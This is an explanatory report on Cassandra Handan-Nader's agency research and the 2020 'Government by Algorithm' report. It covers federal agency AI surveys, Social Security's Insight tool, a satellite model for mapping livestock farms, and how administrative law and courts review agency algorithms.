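# Cassandra Handan-Nader's research and "Government by Algorithm": building, reviewing and testing AI in US agencies

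## Handan-Nader's work and its link to the 2020 report

Cassandra Handan-Nader is a political scientist at New York University who uses statistics and machine learning to study American government. Some of her research is about elections and party polarization. The rest is about how accurately government agencies decide people's claims and whether software can help them enforce the law. A recurring practical question in the agency studies is how an agency would know that its decisions are accurate.

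An office that rules on tens of thousands of claims a year can count its grants and denials from its own records. It needs someone to review a sample of cases again, carefully and independently of the first decision, to estimate how many mistakes it makes. An office with a backlog is already short of the staff time this takes.

Handan-Nader came to the subject through Stanford Law School, where she was a research fellow at the Regulation, Evaluation, and Governance Lab (RegLab) from 2016 to 2018, according to her curriculum vitae of 10 March (Handan-Nader 2026). She already had a bachelor's degree in English from Stanford and a master's in quantitative methods from Columbia. An older RegLab profile says that she had also freelanced as a data scientist in energy, health care and journalism, and that at the law school she designed and analyzed evaluations of public policy. She completed a doctorate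 in political science at Stanford in June 2024, with a minor in computational and mathematical engineering, and New York University appointed her assistant professor that September. Her current RegLab profile still lists regulatory and legal uses of machine learning among her interests, after polarization in Congress and the ideology of candidates.

### Who wrote *Government by Algorithm*

Handan-Nader's agency studies are closely related to *Government by Algorithm* (Engstrom, Ho and colleagues, 2020), but she is not one of the report's authors. The report surveyed the use of AI across US federal agencies and recommended that agencies build their own technical skill, keep their tools accountable and continue testing them. It was commissioned by the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that studies how agencies work and how they might work better. The four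 lead authors, who are also the four people named in the recommended citation, are the law professors David Freeman Engstrom, Daniel Ho and Catherine Sharkey, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then a justice of the Supreme Court of California. The opinions are the authors' own and not necessarily those of ACUS.

The lead authors did not write every chapter together, and the report opens with a list of who did what. These are the chapters that bear most on the recommendations:

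| Chapter of the 2020 report | Authors |
| --- | --- |
| Survey of federal agency use of AI | Engstrom, Ho, Liza Starr |
| Enforcement at the Securities and Exchange Commission | Engstrom |
| Adjudication at the Social Security Administration | Ho, Derin McLeod |
| Building internal capacity | Nitisha Baronia, Engstrom, Ho, Shawn Musgrave, Sharkey |
| Transparency and accountability | Engstrom |
| Hearing rights and algorithmic governance | Engstrom, Amit Haim, Ho |
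| Contractors and competitions | Engstrom, Reed Sawyers |

"Government by Algorithm" does not name Handan-Nader in its full list of authors and contributors or in its acknowledgments, and her CV does not list the report. Some of her co-authors do appear in it. The lead authors thank David Marcus, who worked with her on veterans' appeals, for his comments. Peter Henderson, who later wrote with her on legal language, contributed to the chapter on customs and border protection. A Larry Liu, presumably the co-author of her chapter on satellite images, was a student in the course that started the project.

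### What agencies do, and what the law asks of them

A federal agency is a US government office that carries out laws passed by Congress. Some agencies write rules, as the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) does for water pollution. They usually publish a proposal, accept written comments from anyone, and then issue a final version. Agencies also enforce the rules, and finding violators can be hard. For example, no complete list exists of the country's large livestock farms, and Stanford News (2019) reported that one environmental group had spent more than three years looking for them in images of a single state.

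The third kind of work is adjudication, such as deciding whether an applicant is disabled or an invention deserves a patent. For disability benefits, the Social Security Administration asks a fixed series of questions about whether the applicant is working, whether the impairment is severe, and whether it is on the agency's list of disabling conditions. If it is not on the list, the agency asks whether the applicant could still do a former job or, failing that, any other job. Much of this requires judgment about medical records, and the agency has an enormous number of claims to decide. Engstrom and colleagues cite an inspector general's audit which found that, from 2007 to 2015, the agency cut the average processing time from 512 days to 450, yet the number of pending cases rose from 743,800 to a million. Deciding individual claims in such numbers is called mass adjudication. Veterans' benefits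 are another example. When the 2020 report came out, the Board of Veterans' Appeals had only about 92 judges to hear appeals.

Two bodies of law set the minimum procedure. The Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946 governs how federal agencies make rules and decide cases, and how courts review those actions. In a formal case, the agency must give notice, let the person submit facts and arguments, and put an administrative law judge in charge of any live hearing. The decision must state findings and the reasons for them. The APA requires much less in an informal case, though the agency must normally give a brief statement of its grounds when it denies an application. Many agencies follow procedures between these two, which Congress wrote for their particular programs, such as veterans' appeals.

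The other source is the Constitution, which forbids the government to take away life, liberty or property without due process of law. Due process roughly means notice and a fair chance to be heard by someone impartial. How much of a hearing a person gets depends on a balancing test from *Mathews v. Eldridge*, a 1976 Supreme Court case about disability benefits. Courts weigh the importance of what the person stands to lose, the risk that the existing procedure will produce a wrong result (and how far additional procedure would reduce it), and the government's interest, including cost. An agency's error rate is therefore partly a constitutional matter, and a court without figures for it has to guess.

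Judicial review, in which a court examines whether an agency acted lawfully and with adequate reasons, is the best-known outside check on all this. The court needs reasons to examine, and machine learning can make it hard for an agency to provide them.

### Trained models and explainability

Engstrom and colleagues use "AI" to mean only machine learning. They exclude older "expert systems", for which programmers wrote the rules by hand as a chain of if-then statements. In machine learning, the developer supplies examples instead. In supervised learning, the most familiar form, each example has a label, such as whether an aerial photograph shows a poultry farm. The training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, in small steps until the outputs match the labels more often. The developer then tests the model on labeled examples that were not used in training to see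 how well it works on new cases. In unsupervised learning, the examples have no labels, and the model sorts the data into groups or patterns.

A model's output is often a score. In Handan-Nader's work on farms, the score is the probability, between 0 and 1, that an image contains a farm of a given type. Somebody still has to decide how high a score justifies sending an inspector.

A good test result shows that the model agrees with the labels, but the labels may be wrong. This is an awkward problem for agencies because their labels are often their own past decisions. In enforcement, Engstrom and colleagues note, a model trained on an agency's past prosecutions may keep sending investigators to the same groups and places, and miss new kinds of wrongdoing. The same should hold for benefits, where a model trained on wrong denials would predict more of them and still look accurate.

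Explainability is the degree to which people can be told why a model gave a particular output. Engstrom and colleagues distinguish two obstacles to it. The first is complexity, since a model may combine hundreds or thousands of variables. This makes it hard to isolate what any one of them contributed, and even the engineers may not fully understand how a result came about. The second is that even when a data scientist can write out the rule in full, it may not match anything people believe about how the world works. An applicant who learned that her claim had failed because of a particular interaction among 400 variables would have an explanation of a sort, but she could hardly contest it.

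Techniques for "explainable AI" help to some extent. They rank variables by their influence on the output, or show that influence as a picture. In *Deep Learning with Satellite Imagery to Enhance Environmental Enforcement*, Handan-Nader, Ho and Liu (2020) used a class activation map, which highlights the parts of an image that pushed the model toward its answer. They used it to locate the farm within the image, so that they could center a new image on the farm and classify that one. Such a map could also show an inspector whether the model had reacted to the barns or to something irrelevant next to them, but it would not amount to a legal reason for a penalty. In their chapter on the patent office in the 2020 report, Ho, Urvashi Khandelwal and Alex Yu make the more general point that lawyers and computer scientists both use the word "explainable", but an algorithm that satisfies one group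 need not satisfy the other.

### Her papers on agencies and law

Handan-Nader lists nine publications that bear on agencies, regulation or legal method. The remainder of her list covers elections, polarization and statistics.

- Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), *Deep Learning to Map Concentrated Animal Feeding Operations*: an image model that finds large livestock farms (CAFOs, for short) in North Carolina.
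- Handan-Nader, Ho and Liu (2021), the published version of the satellite chapter: the same case study, set within a review of how regulators use images from above.
- Ho, Handan-Nader, David Ames and Marcus (2019), *Quality Review of Mass Adjudication*: a test of whether the Board of Veterans' Appeals made better decisions because it checked a sample of them for errors.
- Ames, Handan-Nader, Ho and Marcus (2020), *Due Process and Mass Adjudication*: a law review article on the crisis in such systems and how to reform them.
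- Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*: a study of public hygiene grades as a way to regulate restaurants.
- Handan-Nader, Ho and Becky Elias (2020), *Feasible Policy Evaluation by Design*: a randomized trial of mandatory disclosure in King County, Washington. It adapts the stepped-wedge design, in which groups start a policy at different times and those still waiting serve as the comparison.
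- Handan-Nader (2023), *Do Fake Online Comments Pose a Threat to Regulatory Policymaking?*: evidence from the fight over internet regulation, and the only one of the nine that she wrote alone.
- Henderson, Ho, Andrea Vallebueno and Handan-Nader (2024), *Corpus Enigmas and Contradictory Linguistics*: on the tension between word meanings measured from large bodies of text and the way judges interpret words.
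- Vallebueno, Handan-Nader, Christopher Manning and Ho (2024), *Statistical Uncertainty in Word Embeddings*: a way to say how sure one can be about word embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for words in language software.

The two satellite papers are her closest work to agency AI, meaning machine-learning and related tools that an agency uses to make or support its own decisions. The veterans' study and the King County trial are about evaluation, and their methods would apply whether or not a computer was involved in the decisions. She has also released data, including the farm images and a set of public comments to the Federal Communications Commission.

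### Citations in both directions

Handan-Nader's main link to the 2020 report is that Engstrom and colleagues cite her work in at least nine endnotes. One, in the chapter on the Securities and Exchange Commission, cites both satellite papers. Six, in the Social Security chapter, cite one or both of the papers on veterans' appeals and mass adjudication. Two more are in the part of the report that contains the recommendations.

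The report makes its most substantial use of her work in an endnote to the section on building internal capacity, which concerns the limits of lawsuits and appeals as a check on algorithms. Engstrom and colleagues argue there that challenges to single decisions may never reach the source of an error that runs through a whole system, and that careful design followed by continued monitoring and testing may do more good. They cite the veterans' study for the general case against relying on individuals to correct such errors by enforcing their own rights. That study is about veterans' judges, not algorithms, so Engstrom and colleagues are extending its argument to software themselves.

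Handan-Nader and colleagues cite *Administering by Algorithm*, a 2019 work for the Administrative Conference with the same four lead authors as the 2020 report. It is evidently that report under its working title. They cite it briefly to explain that agencies are slow to adopt new techniques because of old software and databases, a shortage of skilled people, and institutions that are badly placed to take up rapid advances in machine learning.

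These citations should not count as two research groups independently reaching the same view. Ho, who directs RegLab, co-wrote eight of the nine papers above and was a lead author of the 2020 report. He also wrote the report's Social Security chapter, where most of the citations are, with one co-author. The citations show that the report's authors found Handan-Nader's results useful, but not that she agrees with their recommendations.

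### Her own position on agency AI

For 2025 and 2026, Handan-Nader lists papers on state legislative elections and on a statistical method for sparse networks, a session of short talks at New York University on how AI is affecting research and society, and membership of a faculty group on generative AI literacy. None of this is about AI in government agencies, so it adds little to what is known of her position on the subject. That position has to be inferred from her papers, nearly all of which have coauthors and present joint views.

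Handan-Nader and colleagues come closest to stating their view at the end of the satellite chapter. They are enthusiastic about the technology but note its limits. A model can detect that a farm has appeared, but it cannot show that the farm caused environmental harm, or that a warning letter or inspection prompted by the model was worth its cost. Those are causal questions that need other statistical methods. They therefore want agencies to pilot, test and evaluate any system that relies on such images. They also ask for some patience with error, because agencies must always choose where to send limited staff, and an early tool can help with that choice without being right every time.

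That tolerance makes sense for a tool that suggests where to look, because a person can check the image if the model mistakes an airplane hangar for a poultry barn. The chapter's argument for patience does not extend to decisions about disability benefits, where a wrong denial can leave someone without an income for the year or more that an appeal takes.

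## Survey and prototype evidence: building AI tools inside agencies

One of the 2020 report's main recommendations is that agencies should have in-house capacity, meaning their own staff, data and systems for building, judging and maintaining technical tools. Part of the evidence is a survey of who built the tools that agencies already had.

### Who built the tools

Engstrom, Ho and Starr started from a list of roughly 300 federal agencies. They dropped those with fewer than 400 employees, along with 21 military and intelligence bodies, which left 142. From January to August 2019, their team searched agency websites, press releases, congressional testimony and similar sources for signs that an agency had used or considered using machine learning for a core function.

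"Government by Algorithm" reports 157 uses of AI at 64 agencies, or 45% of the agencies studied. An agency counted even if it had only made plans. About 7% of the agencies accounted for 70% of all the uses, and only 53 uses were fully deployed. The computer scientists on the team rated 12% of the uses as highly sophisticated, but that is closer to a minimum than an estimate, because they could not find enough public documentation to judge 61% of them. Of the uses they could rate, 31% were highly sophisticated.

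Agency staff had developed 84 of the uses, or 53%. Another 33% came from commercial contractors, and 14% from non-commercial sources such as university partnerships and public competitions. The in-house share was a surprise because most earlier writing on the subject had concentrated on contractors. Engstrom and colleagues took it as a sign of "substantial creative appetite within agencies".

Agencies have since had to report their own AI uses to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office. Das, Vashistha and colleagues (2026), in *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories*, counted 710 entries for 2023, 2,133 for 2024 and 3,611 for 2025. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) gives 1,757 for 2024, which looks like an earlier count. It therefore puts growth from 2024 to 2025 at 105%, while the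 larger figure gives about 70%. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* shows the number of agencies reporting uses rising from 21 in 2023 to 41 in 2025, including 11 small agencies, up from none.

The table sets the survey's breakdown beside the shares that Das and colleagues calculated for entries that had to answer the question.

| Who developed the tool | 2019 search | 2024 inventory | 2025 inventory |
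| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agency staff | 53% | 31.8% | 34.1% |
| Contractors or vendors | 33% | 35.3% | 37.3% |
| Staff and contractors together | no separate figure | 11.7% | 26.1% |
| Non-commercial partners, competitions | 14% | no separate figure | no separate figure |
| No answer | not applicable | about 20% | under 3% |

The 2019 team saw only public information. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) told agencies to list every use from pre-deployment to retirement, including AI embedded in other software and tools that a third party had built or bought for them. This broader reporting probably captures more vendors' products, so it would be wrong to conclude that in-house work collapsed after 2019.

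The apparent rise from 2024 to 2025 is also doubtful. Excluding blank answers, the share of uses built by staff alone fell from about 40% to 35%, while the share built jointly grew from about 15% to 27%. The CIO Council's *AI in Action*, an official summary that seems to cover the 2024 inventory, reports that about half of all uses were developed in-house. Counting joint projects as in-house and ignoring the blanks gives a similar figure.

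The 2025 entries also leave out much of the AI that federal employees use most, because OMB moved common commercial products to a separate file. Each agency answers once in that file for the whole organization, and 37 of the 45 agencies in it named Microsoft Copilot. The table is best read as describing custom tools and larger purchases. Among these, the mixed category is growing fastest, so the choice between building and buying is less stark than it looked in 2020.

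### The argument for building

Two chapters of the 2020 report deal with that choice. Baronia, Engstrom, Ho, Musgrave and Sharkey wrote the one on internal capacity, and Engstrom and Sawyers wrote the one on contractors and competitions.

Baronia and her co-authors start from the general point that government purchasing works well when the product is standard and the buyer can easily check its quality. It works badly when the job involves discretion and poor work is hard to spot, because a contractor can cut corners without the agency noticing. For example, they say contracting out makes more sense for police cars than for police officers.

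Some AI work, such as upgrading computers or merging databases, is closer to the police car. A program that checks whether a judge has applied the disability rules correctly is closer to the police officer. Someone has to decide what the rules require in each situation before the code can be written. An outside engineer may not know what they require, and an agency without technical staff may not be able to tell that the engineer got it wrong.

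Maintenance is another reason to build in-house. Fraudsters change their methods, so an enforcement model trained on last year's cases needs frequent revision, and getting those revisions through procurement is slow.

Where software developers work can matter as much as who employs them. James Ridgway, who helped oversee a new case-management system at the Board of Veterans' Appeals, made sure that the government's visiting software team stayed on site. He did not want to wait two years and then receive a system that nobody would use.

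Engstrom and Sawyers describe several advantages of using contractors. Firms can offer salaries that civil service pay caps rule out, and they can hire and fire more freely. A long line of academic research finds that private firms often produce the same goods more cheaply. Their tools may also be more advanced. An agency that builds its own tools may first have to fix its underlying data systems and software. When the report came out, Social Security had more than 14 petabytes of data spread over roughly 200 databases, and most of the supporting software was in COBOL, a programming language from the 1950s.

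"Government by Algorithm" lists drawbacks that mostly concern information. The Department of Homeland Security reported that it could not explain the failure rates of its iris scanners because the technology was proprietary. Such trade secrecy can also obstruct courts. A contractor that built a classification tool for the patent office advertised that experience to sell services to patent applicants, an obvious conflict of interest.

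Better contracts could prevent some of this. For example, an agency could refuse to pay for a scanner until it had seen the error rates. But someone at the agency has to know to ask for them and be able to understand them. This need for in-house expertise seems the most secure part of the argument, because it applies even to an agency that buys all its tools.

Agencies can use competitions and partnerships to seek outside talent without a conventional contract. The survey team documented 28 competitions, but for half of them it found no public evidence that the agency had adopted the result or intended to.

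### How Social Security built Insight

The report's main example of in-house work is Insight, a program that checks disability decisions at the Social Security Administration. It reads a decision, combines it with the claimant's records, and raises any of about 30 "quality flags". A simple flag marks a citation to a regulation that does not exist. A harder one compares the physical capacity that the decision attributes to the claimant with a job's listed demands. Some checks are hand-written rules, others are trained classifiers, and many combine the two. The developers included a flag only if it was more than 80% accurate. The adjudicator has to look into each flag, as Insight does not decide claims.

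Kurt Glaze, an agency attorney who became a programmer, was its principal developer. He chose the flags he would have wanted when he decided cases himself. The appeals office where the project began had already turned the agency's policy into a decision tree with about 2,000 possible types of case. A vendor probably could not have produced such a tree from a contract specification. The office could hire only attorneys, so Gerald Ray, a senior official there, looked for attorneys who could also program or analyze data.

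In a later, more complicated account, *Artificial Intelligence for Adjudication*, Glaze, Ho and colleagues (2022) report that the agency turned down the office's early requests for staff. The office responded with what the paper calls "stealth innovation". It raised output from 94 cases per staff member in 2009 to 161 in 2017, and used the spare capacity to move about 6% of its people into exploratory data work. Once the Insight prototype had shown promise, the agency spent millions of dollars over several years to make it usable by thousands of people, with contractors doing some of the work. Insight would therefore be a joint project in the 2025 inventory's terms.

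It was also fragile, because it depended on a few unusual people and a sympathetic manager. Glaze and colleagues note that staff who do such work still have no clear path to promotion. Glaze and Ray are two of the four authors, so they are partly assessing their own achievement. They do say that formal evaluation of Insight's effect on accuracy has been limited.

Insight is good evidence that legal knowledge helped to produce the tool, but weaker evidence that the tool improved decisions. The survey doesn't help with the second question, because it counts who built the tools and does not compare how well they worked. Agencies may build the tools they are good at building and buy the rest. If so, the in-house majority is weak evidence about whether an agency should build its next tool itself. A fair test would give the same task to agency staff and to a contractor and score both tools on the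 same cases.

### The farm model, step by step

Handan-Nader and Ho's model for finding large livestock farms is not such a test either, since they built it at a university and had no contractor's version to compare it with. But they did measure its accuracy, and few of the tools in the survey have public accuracy figures.

The idea came out of a class on food law. In *Deep learning to map concentrated animal feeding operations*, a blog post he signed with Handan-Nader, Ho explains that the EPA's data on these farms were out of date, probably because of litigation over its authority to require permits. But two environmental groups had recently searched North Carolina for farms by hand, and one of them shared the locations.

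Handan-Nader and colleagues describe the method in their 2021 chapter:

1. The team took aerial photographs of the whole state from a free Department of Agriculture program. At one meter per pixel, they cut them into 1,684,879 square tiles, each large enough to hold most of a typical farm.
2. Undergraduates checked tiles against the groups' locations and labeled about 24,000 of them as showing a poultry farm, a swine farm or neither. In the early weeks two people labeled the same tiles until they had agreed on a protocol. The team kept a quarter of the labeled tiles for testing.
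3. They took a neural network that had already learned from a very large collection of ordinary photographs, and retrained its final layer on the farms. This is transfer learning. The earlier layers already detect edges and shapes, so the network needs thousands of new examples where it might otherwise need millions.
4. Only about one tile in 270 showed a farm, so they repeated the farm images in training until the classes were balanced. They also added look-alikes, such as mobile home parks and airplane hangars.
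5. They trained separate models for poultry and swine, because one tile can contain both.
6. They re-centered the high-scoring poultry tiles with the class activation map and scored them again. This turned a pile of tiles into a list of sites.

The poultry model's "area under the curve" was 0.99 on test images that showed a good part of the farm. This means the model gave a random farm image a higher score than a random image without a farm 99% of the time.

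The list of sites was less impressive. The team checked all 4,659 predicted poultry sites by hand and found that 73% were real, leaving roughly 1,260 false alarms. The two results are compatible because farms are rare. A model that wrongly flagged one empty tile in a thousand would still produce nearly 1,700 false alarms across the state.

The model's list contained 70% of the poultry farms that the environmental groups had found, plus 15% more that their count lacked, probably because the photographs and the count came from different dates. Both percentages seem to be relative to the groups' hand count. If so, the groups had found about 4,000 farms and the model missed about 1,200 of them. Nobody knows the true total, so the actual miss rate could be higher or lower than 30%.

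The model did better in a smaller test around a feed mill built in 2011. De Witte (2019), in *How machine learning can help regulators*, quotes the original paper's finding that the model detected 93% of the poultry farms in the area and was 97% accurate about which ones had appeared after the mill opened.

Handan-Nader and her co-authors estimate that the 70% took 0.28% of the effort of a manual search. This appears to be 4,659 sites divided by 1.68 million tiles. The estimate leaves out the work of building the model and of labeling images, which were about five times as numerous as the sites to check. The saving is still very large, and it grows if an agency can reuse the model on later photographs, but the agency would need to budget for more than 0.28%.

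### From a map to an inspection

The more serious limit for enforcement is that a farm on the map may be doing nothing wrong. De Witte reports, citing Ho, that only operations that actually discharge pollutants into waterways need a federal permit. In North Carolina, poultry farms that store dry litter do not need a separate permit for it. New photographs come every three years, so they would rarely show a spill.

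No inspector used the list in the study, so the results don't show how many violations an agency would find per visit with it, or whether it would find more than with its usual methods. A trial could measure both by giving the list to inspectors in some randomly chosen counties and comparing their results with those in the other counties.

The prototype supports the claim that a small team that knows both the law and the data can build something useful from existing parts. In 2004, the EPA had tried to find swine farms in part of one North Carolina county by classifying land cover, a poor method because many farms look like cropland. Fifteen years later, a law professor, a research fellow and a group of students could cover the whole state using free government photographs, a commercial image platform, Google's software and a list from activists. The prototype doesn't show that such a team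 has to work for an agency. Its arrangement is closest to the 14% in the survey that came from non-commercial partners.

The 2021 chapter is consistent with that reading. Its authors mention old systems, short staffing and institutional obstacles that hold agencies back, along with a cultural obstacle, which is officials' doubt that satellite images are reliable enough for enforcement. The pilots they ask for are partly meant to overcome this doubt. They see university partnerships as promising, and note that RegLab and a University of Chicago lab had already joined with environmental agencies to pilot data science in enforcement. They do not argue against contractors. Their narrower concern about the private sector is that building prototypes like theirs would become much harder if the government began to charge for its aerial photographs, as it had considered doing.

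Later mapping has improved on the first model. In *Mapping industrial poultry operations at scale with deep learning and aerial imagery*, Robinson, Chugg and colleagues (2021) outlined individual barns instead of scoring whole tiles, and made the first public national map of poultry farms. Ho was a co-author, with researchers from RegLab and Microsoft. The team trained the model on barns in Delaware, Maryland and Virginia, then gave it a demanding test in ten California counties, where the landscape is quite different. It found 87% of the poultry farms there, and up to 83% of its detections were correct.

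Robinson and colleagues owed much of their accuracy to knowledge of the poultry industry. A handful of companies control American poultry production and require their farmers to build to a standard, so the barns look alike everywhere. The researchers discarded any detection that was the wrong size or shape for a barn, or that overlapped a road. In their test area on the East Coast, this raised the share of correct detections for one model from 27% to 87%, while the share of barns found fell only from 97% to 95%. This supports the view that people who understand the task build better tools, though these researchers worked for a university and a software company, not an agency.

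Other researchers have moved closer to what an enforcement office needs. *Detecting Environmental Violations with Satellite Imagery in Near Real Time* (2022) is about detecting manure soon after a farm spreads it on fields, which is a likely permit violation, rather than just detecting buildings. In *PRISM-CAFO*, Marathe and Adiga (2026) first identify barns, manure lagoons and silos, then use them to classify the farm, so an inspector can see the basis for the prediction. *CAFOSat* (2026), a labeled dataset covering 20 states, is affected by an old problem with official records, which often omit small farms and farms without permits. A model trained on such records learns to miss those farms.

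### Staff and purchasing rules since 2025

Federal policy now encourages agencies to adopt AI quickly. According to ExecutiveGov, OMB told agencies in April 2025 guidance to expand lower-risk uses, oversee high-impact ones, assess how mature their AI work is, and buy in ways that avoid lock-in to a single vendor. Avoiding lock-in is hard without staff who can judge whether another supplier's system would work as well.

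The inventories contain little about whether agencies have such staff. In 2024 OMB asked about access to computing resources, and roughly one in five entries reported no central intake or no process for requesting them. OMB dropped those questions in 2025. The remaining evidence is scattered and not encouraging. Das and colleagues found an office that described itself as "already operating lean", and another that used AI to summarize complaints because it had too few people. Only 18.1% of high-impact uses, which can significantly affect people's rights or safety, had established training for their operators. Most of these were at Homeland Security and Social Security.

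Will (2026), in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*, reported that in October 2026 an IT official at the Department of Agriculture called it "untenable" to keep a human in the loop after staff cuts. The farm model, which the department's photographs made possible, needs a person to remove the quarter of its list that is wrong, and Insight needs an adjudicator with time to look into the flags. Such cuts would weaken both tools, regardless of who built them.

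## Legal analysis: explanations and judicial review of agency algorithms

Courts, like the staff who check a tool's output, are a safeguard against its mistakes. In two chapters of the 2020 report, Engstrom (on transparency) and Engstrom, Haim and Ho (on hearings) consider how well judges can do that job. Both chapters are based on legal doctrine and the report's case studies and contain no measurements, so they can show where existing law fits algorithms badly, but not how often this leads to a wrong decision.

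### The limits of explanation

An ideal account of a decision would include the main factors that drove it, but even a model's engineers may not know them. Engstrom adds that publishing everything may not help. A claimant could receive the source code and training data, watch the system run, and still not learn why it gave her claim a low score, and a judge might not learn why either. If the engineers can't make sense of an output, Engstrom sees little reason to think that people with less training will.

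But people can sometimes tell that a system is wrong without knowing how it works. In 2016 Arkansas hired a software company to automate its assessments of disabled patients' needs. The Regulatory Review's *AI as 'Arbitrary' Intelligence* (2026) recounts that the algorithm cut an amputee's home care because the patient had no "foot problems". A score that is slightly too low for a whole group of patients would be much harder to notice.

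One proposed remedy is to supplement a partial explanation of the decision with a general account of the system, covering its data, design and the factors that usually matter. Another is to require simpler models, for example by capping the number of variables or banning deep learning. Engstrom objects that simpler models may be less accurate. At the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a simpler model might be easier to inspect but send investigators after innocent firms. He gives no figures for the loss of accuracy, which probably varies a lot between tasks. An agency could estimate it by running a simple and a complex model on the same past cases.

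Disclosure can also help people evade enforcement. The SEC uses a model to try to identify likely wrongdoers from the forms investment advisers file each year. An adviser who knew which phrases raised the score could leave them out. In the 2020 report's chapter on gaming, Engstrom, Ho and Starr note that patent applicants could add random noise to their images to steer an application toward a unit that grants more patents. Large firms with their own data scientists would be best at this, so smaller firms might face more of the enforcement.

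The SEC's model learns from past referrals to the enforcement staff, and retraining it as new referrals arrive can change it. The version in use may differ from the one the public commented on, and the model may no longer make the error behind a decision by the time a judge hears the case. Keeping a copy of every version would help the judge, but the public's comments would still be about an earlier model.

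Engstrom finds open code easier to defend in benefits programs than in enforcement, because people claiming disability or veterans' benefits have less opportunity to game a model and a wrong denial does them serious harm. Even in benefits programs, the Privacy Act protects claimants' data and a contractor may assert trade secrets. In a later report to ACUS, *Artificial Intelligence and Regulatory Enforcement*, Karanicolas (2024) would push enforcement agencies toward openness too. He would let them withhold material only if its release would clearly harm the administration of justice and that harm outweighed the public interest in seeing it.

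### Statutes before the Constitution

Most academic debate about government algorithms had concerned constitutional due process. Engstrom expected statutes to matter more, because judges avoid constitutional questions when they can decide a case on another ground. For example, if a claimant argues that an agency denied her due process and also failed to give the reasons the APA requires, a court that rules for her under the APA need not decide the due process claim.

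Sharkey, a lead author of the 2020 report, and Barrena Hyneman find no national law that sets requirements for agencies' use of AI in their survey *United States* (2026). OMB's memos bind the agencies, but they give individuals no right to sue over a breach. Judges therefore have to apply the Administrative Procedure Act, a 1946 statute, to agencies' software.

The first obstacle to judicial review of enforcement is *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985). Death row prisoners had asked the Food and Drug Administration to act against the use of certain drugs in executions, and the agency refused. The Supreme Court held that courts should presume they cannot review a decision not to enforce. Such decisions often depend on how to use limited staff, which judges find hard to reconstruct or second-guess. The presumption does not hold if Congress has set a clear standard or the agency has wholly abandoned its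 duty.

Engstrom thinks algorithms could make this problem better or worse. A model that nobody can interpret gives judges another reason not to intervene. But a model also puts an agency's priorities in one place, when before they were scattered among many investigators' judgments. If the EPA ranked livestock farms for inspection, for example, a court could ask whether the ranking left out a type of farm that Congress wanted inspected. This would work only if the court could see the ranking and inspectors followed it.

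### When a model counts as a rule

An agency must normally take public comments only on rules that bind the public or the agency's own decisions. It can usually issue internal guidance without doing so. Engstrom argues that an enforcement algorithm may qualify as a rule because it encodes legal principles and the agency's priorities.

In *Heckler v. Campbell* (1983), the Supreme Court let Social Security use general rules to settle issues that recur across disability claims, even though the statute calls for individual determinations. A hand-written program of if-then statements resembles such a rule. A trained model is harder to classify because nobody wrote its rule down and the rule may change with new data. Engstrom, Haim and Ho conclude that whether a model is binding is partly an empirical question that depends on how closely staff follow it and how much it adapts. If examiners accepted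 99 of every 100 recommendations, the model would be close to a binding rule even if the agency described it as advice.

Social Security's Quick Disability Determination model picks out claims that are likely to succeed so that staff can process them quickly. Sharkey and Barrena Hyneman report that from 2010 the agency let examiners grant such claims without involving a medical expert. Engstrom, Haim and Ho ask whether the agency should have opened the system to public comment and disclosed more about the model, but they do not answer the question.

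Agencies have good reason to prefer the guidance label because, as Haim (2024) notes in *The Administrative State and Artificial Intelligence*, they can amend guidance without a laborious procedure and need not publish documentation for it. An agency that had to take comments before every retraining might retrain less often. The law is unsettled, and Sharkey and Barrena Hyneman describe a debate over whether a model is itself a rule or an input to a decision, in which case the agency would have to disclose and explain it.

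One of Engstrom's reform ideas is to amend the APA so that it says when an algorithm needs public comment. The trigger could be whether staff must use the tool or merely may, which he admits is a crude test. A more technical trigger would be the risk score at which the agency acts. Suppose an agency oversees 1,000 firms, 50 of which are breaking the law. A model scores each firm from 0 to 1, and the agency investigates every firm above a chosen threshold. The results might look like this:

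| Threshold | Firms investigated | Violators found | False alarms | Violators missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 200 | 45 | 155 | 5 |
| 0.6 | 80 | 35 | 45 | 15 |
| 0.9 | 20 | 15 | 5 | 35 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.6 to 0.3 catches ten more violators but puts 110 more innocent firms through an investigation. That is probably a bad trade for late forms and a good one for poison in drinking water. Data scientists have no special authority to make this choice, so Engstrom would invite public comment on it. The agency could publish a table like this one without helping evaders much, because the table wouldn't reveal the model's variables.

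Engstrom also says that a higher threshold increases the risk of displacing human discretion, presumably because investigators are less likely to question a flag that the model rates as almost certainly correct.

### Arbitrary-and-capricious review

The APA requires courts to set aside agency action that is "arbitrary" or "capricious". Under the Supreme Court's 1983 *State Farm* decision, an agency must examine the relevant data and give a satisfactory explanation. It may not rely on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider, or ignore an important aspect of the problem. Judges have long disagreed about whether to apply this standard deferentially or take a "hard look" at the agency's decision. Engstrom expected algorithms to revive the disagreement but did not predict which side would win.

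A court can't easily rule out an improper factor if nobody knows which factors affected the model's output. The Regulatory Review explains that having the model generate a reason doesn't solve this, because that reason may not be the actual cause of the output. Courts already face a similar problem, called pretext, when officials give a respectable reason in place of the real one. The Center for Progressive Reform is worried about SweetREX, a government tool that runs mainly on Google's Gemini model. Officials are unlikely to know in full how Google trained Gemini, yet the APA requires them to explain how they reached a decision on a regulation.

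How serious this is depends on what the tool does. Lee (2026), in *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies*, reports that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses generative AI to judge whether commenters support or oppose a proposed rule. The agency could check that work by having people read a sample of the comments. Checking a model that proposed the policy and wrote the justification would be much harder.

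Sharkey and Barrena Hyneman cite *Sierra Club v. Costle* (1981), in which a federal appeals court accepted computer-assisted decisions provided the agency opened the method to public comment, identified its uncertainties, and kept responsibility for the decision. An agency can meet these conditions without explaining each output. They contrast *Costle* with a 2011 Massachusetts ruling against a decision a computer had made autonomously, and with an Arkansas case in which, on their reading, the court required the agency to understand its model and explain the reasons for the model's output.

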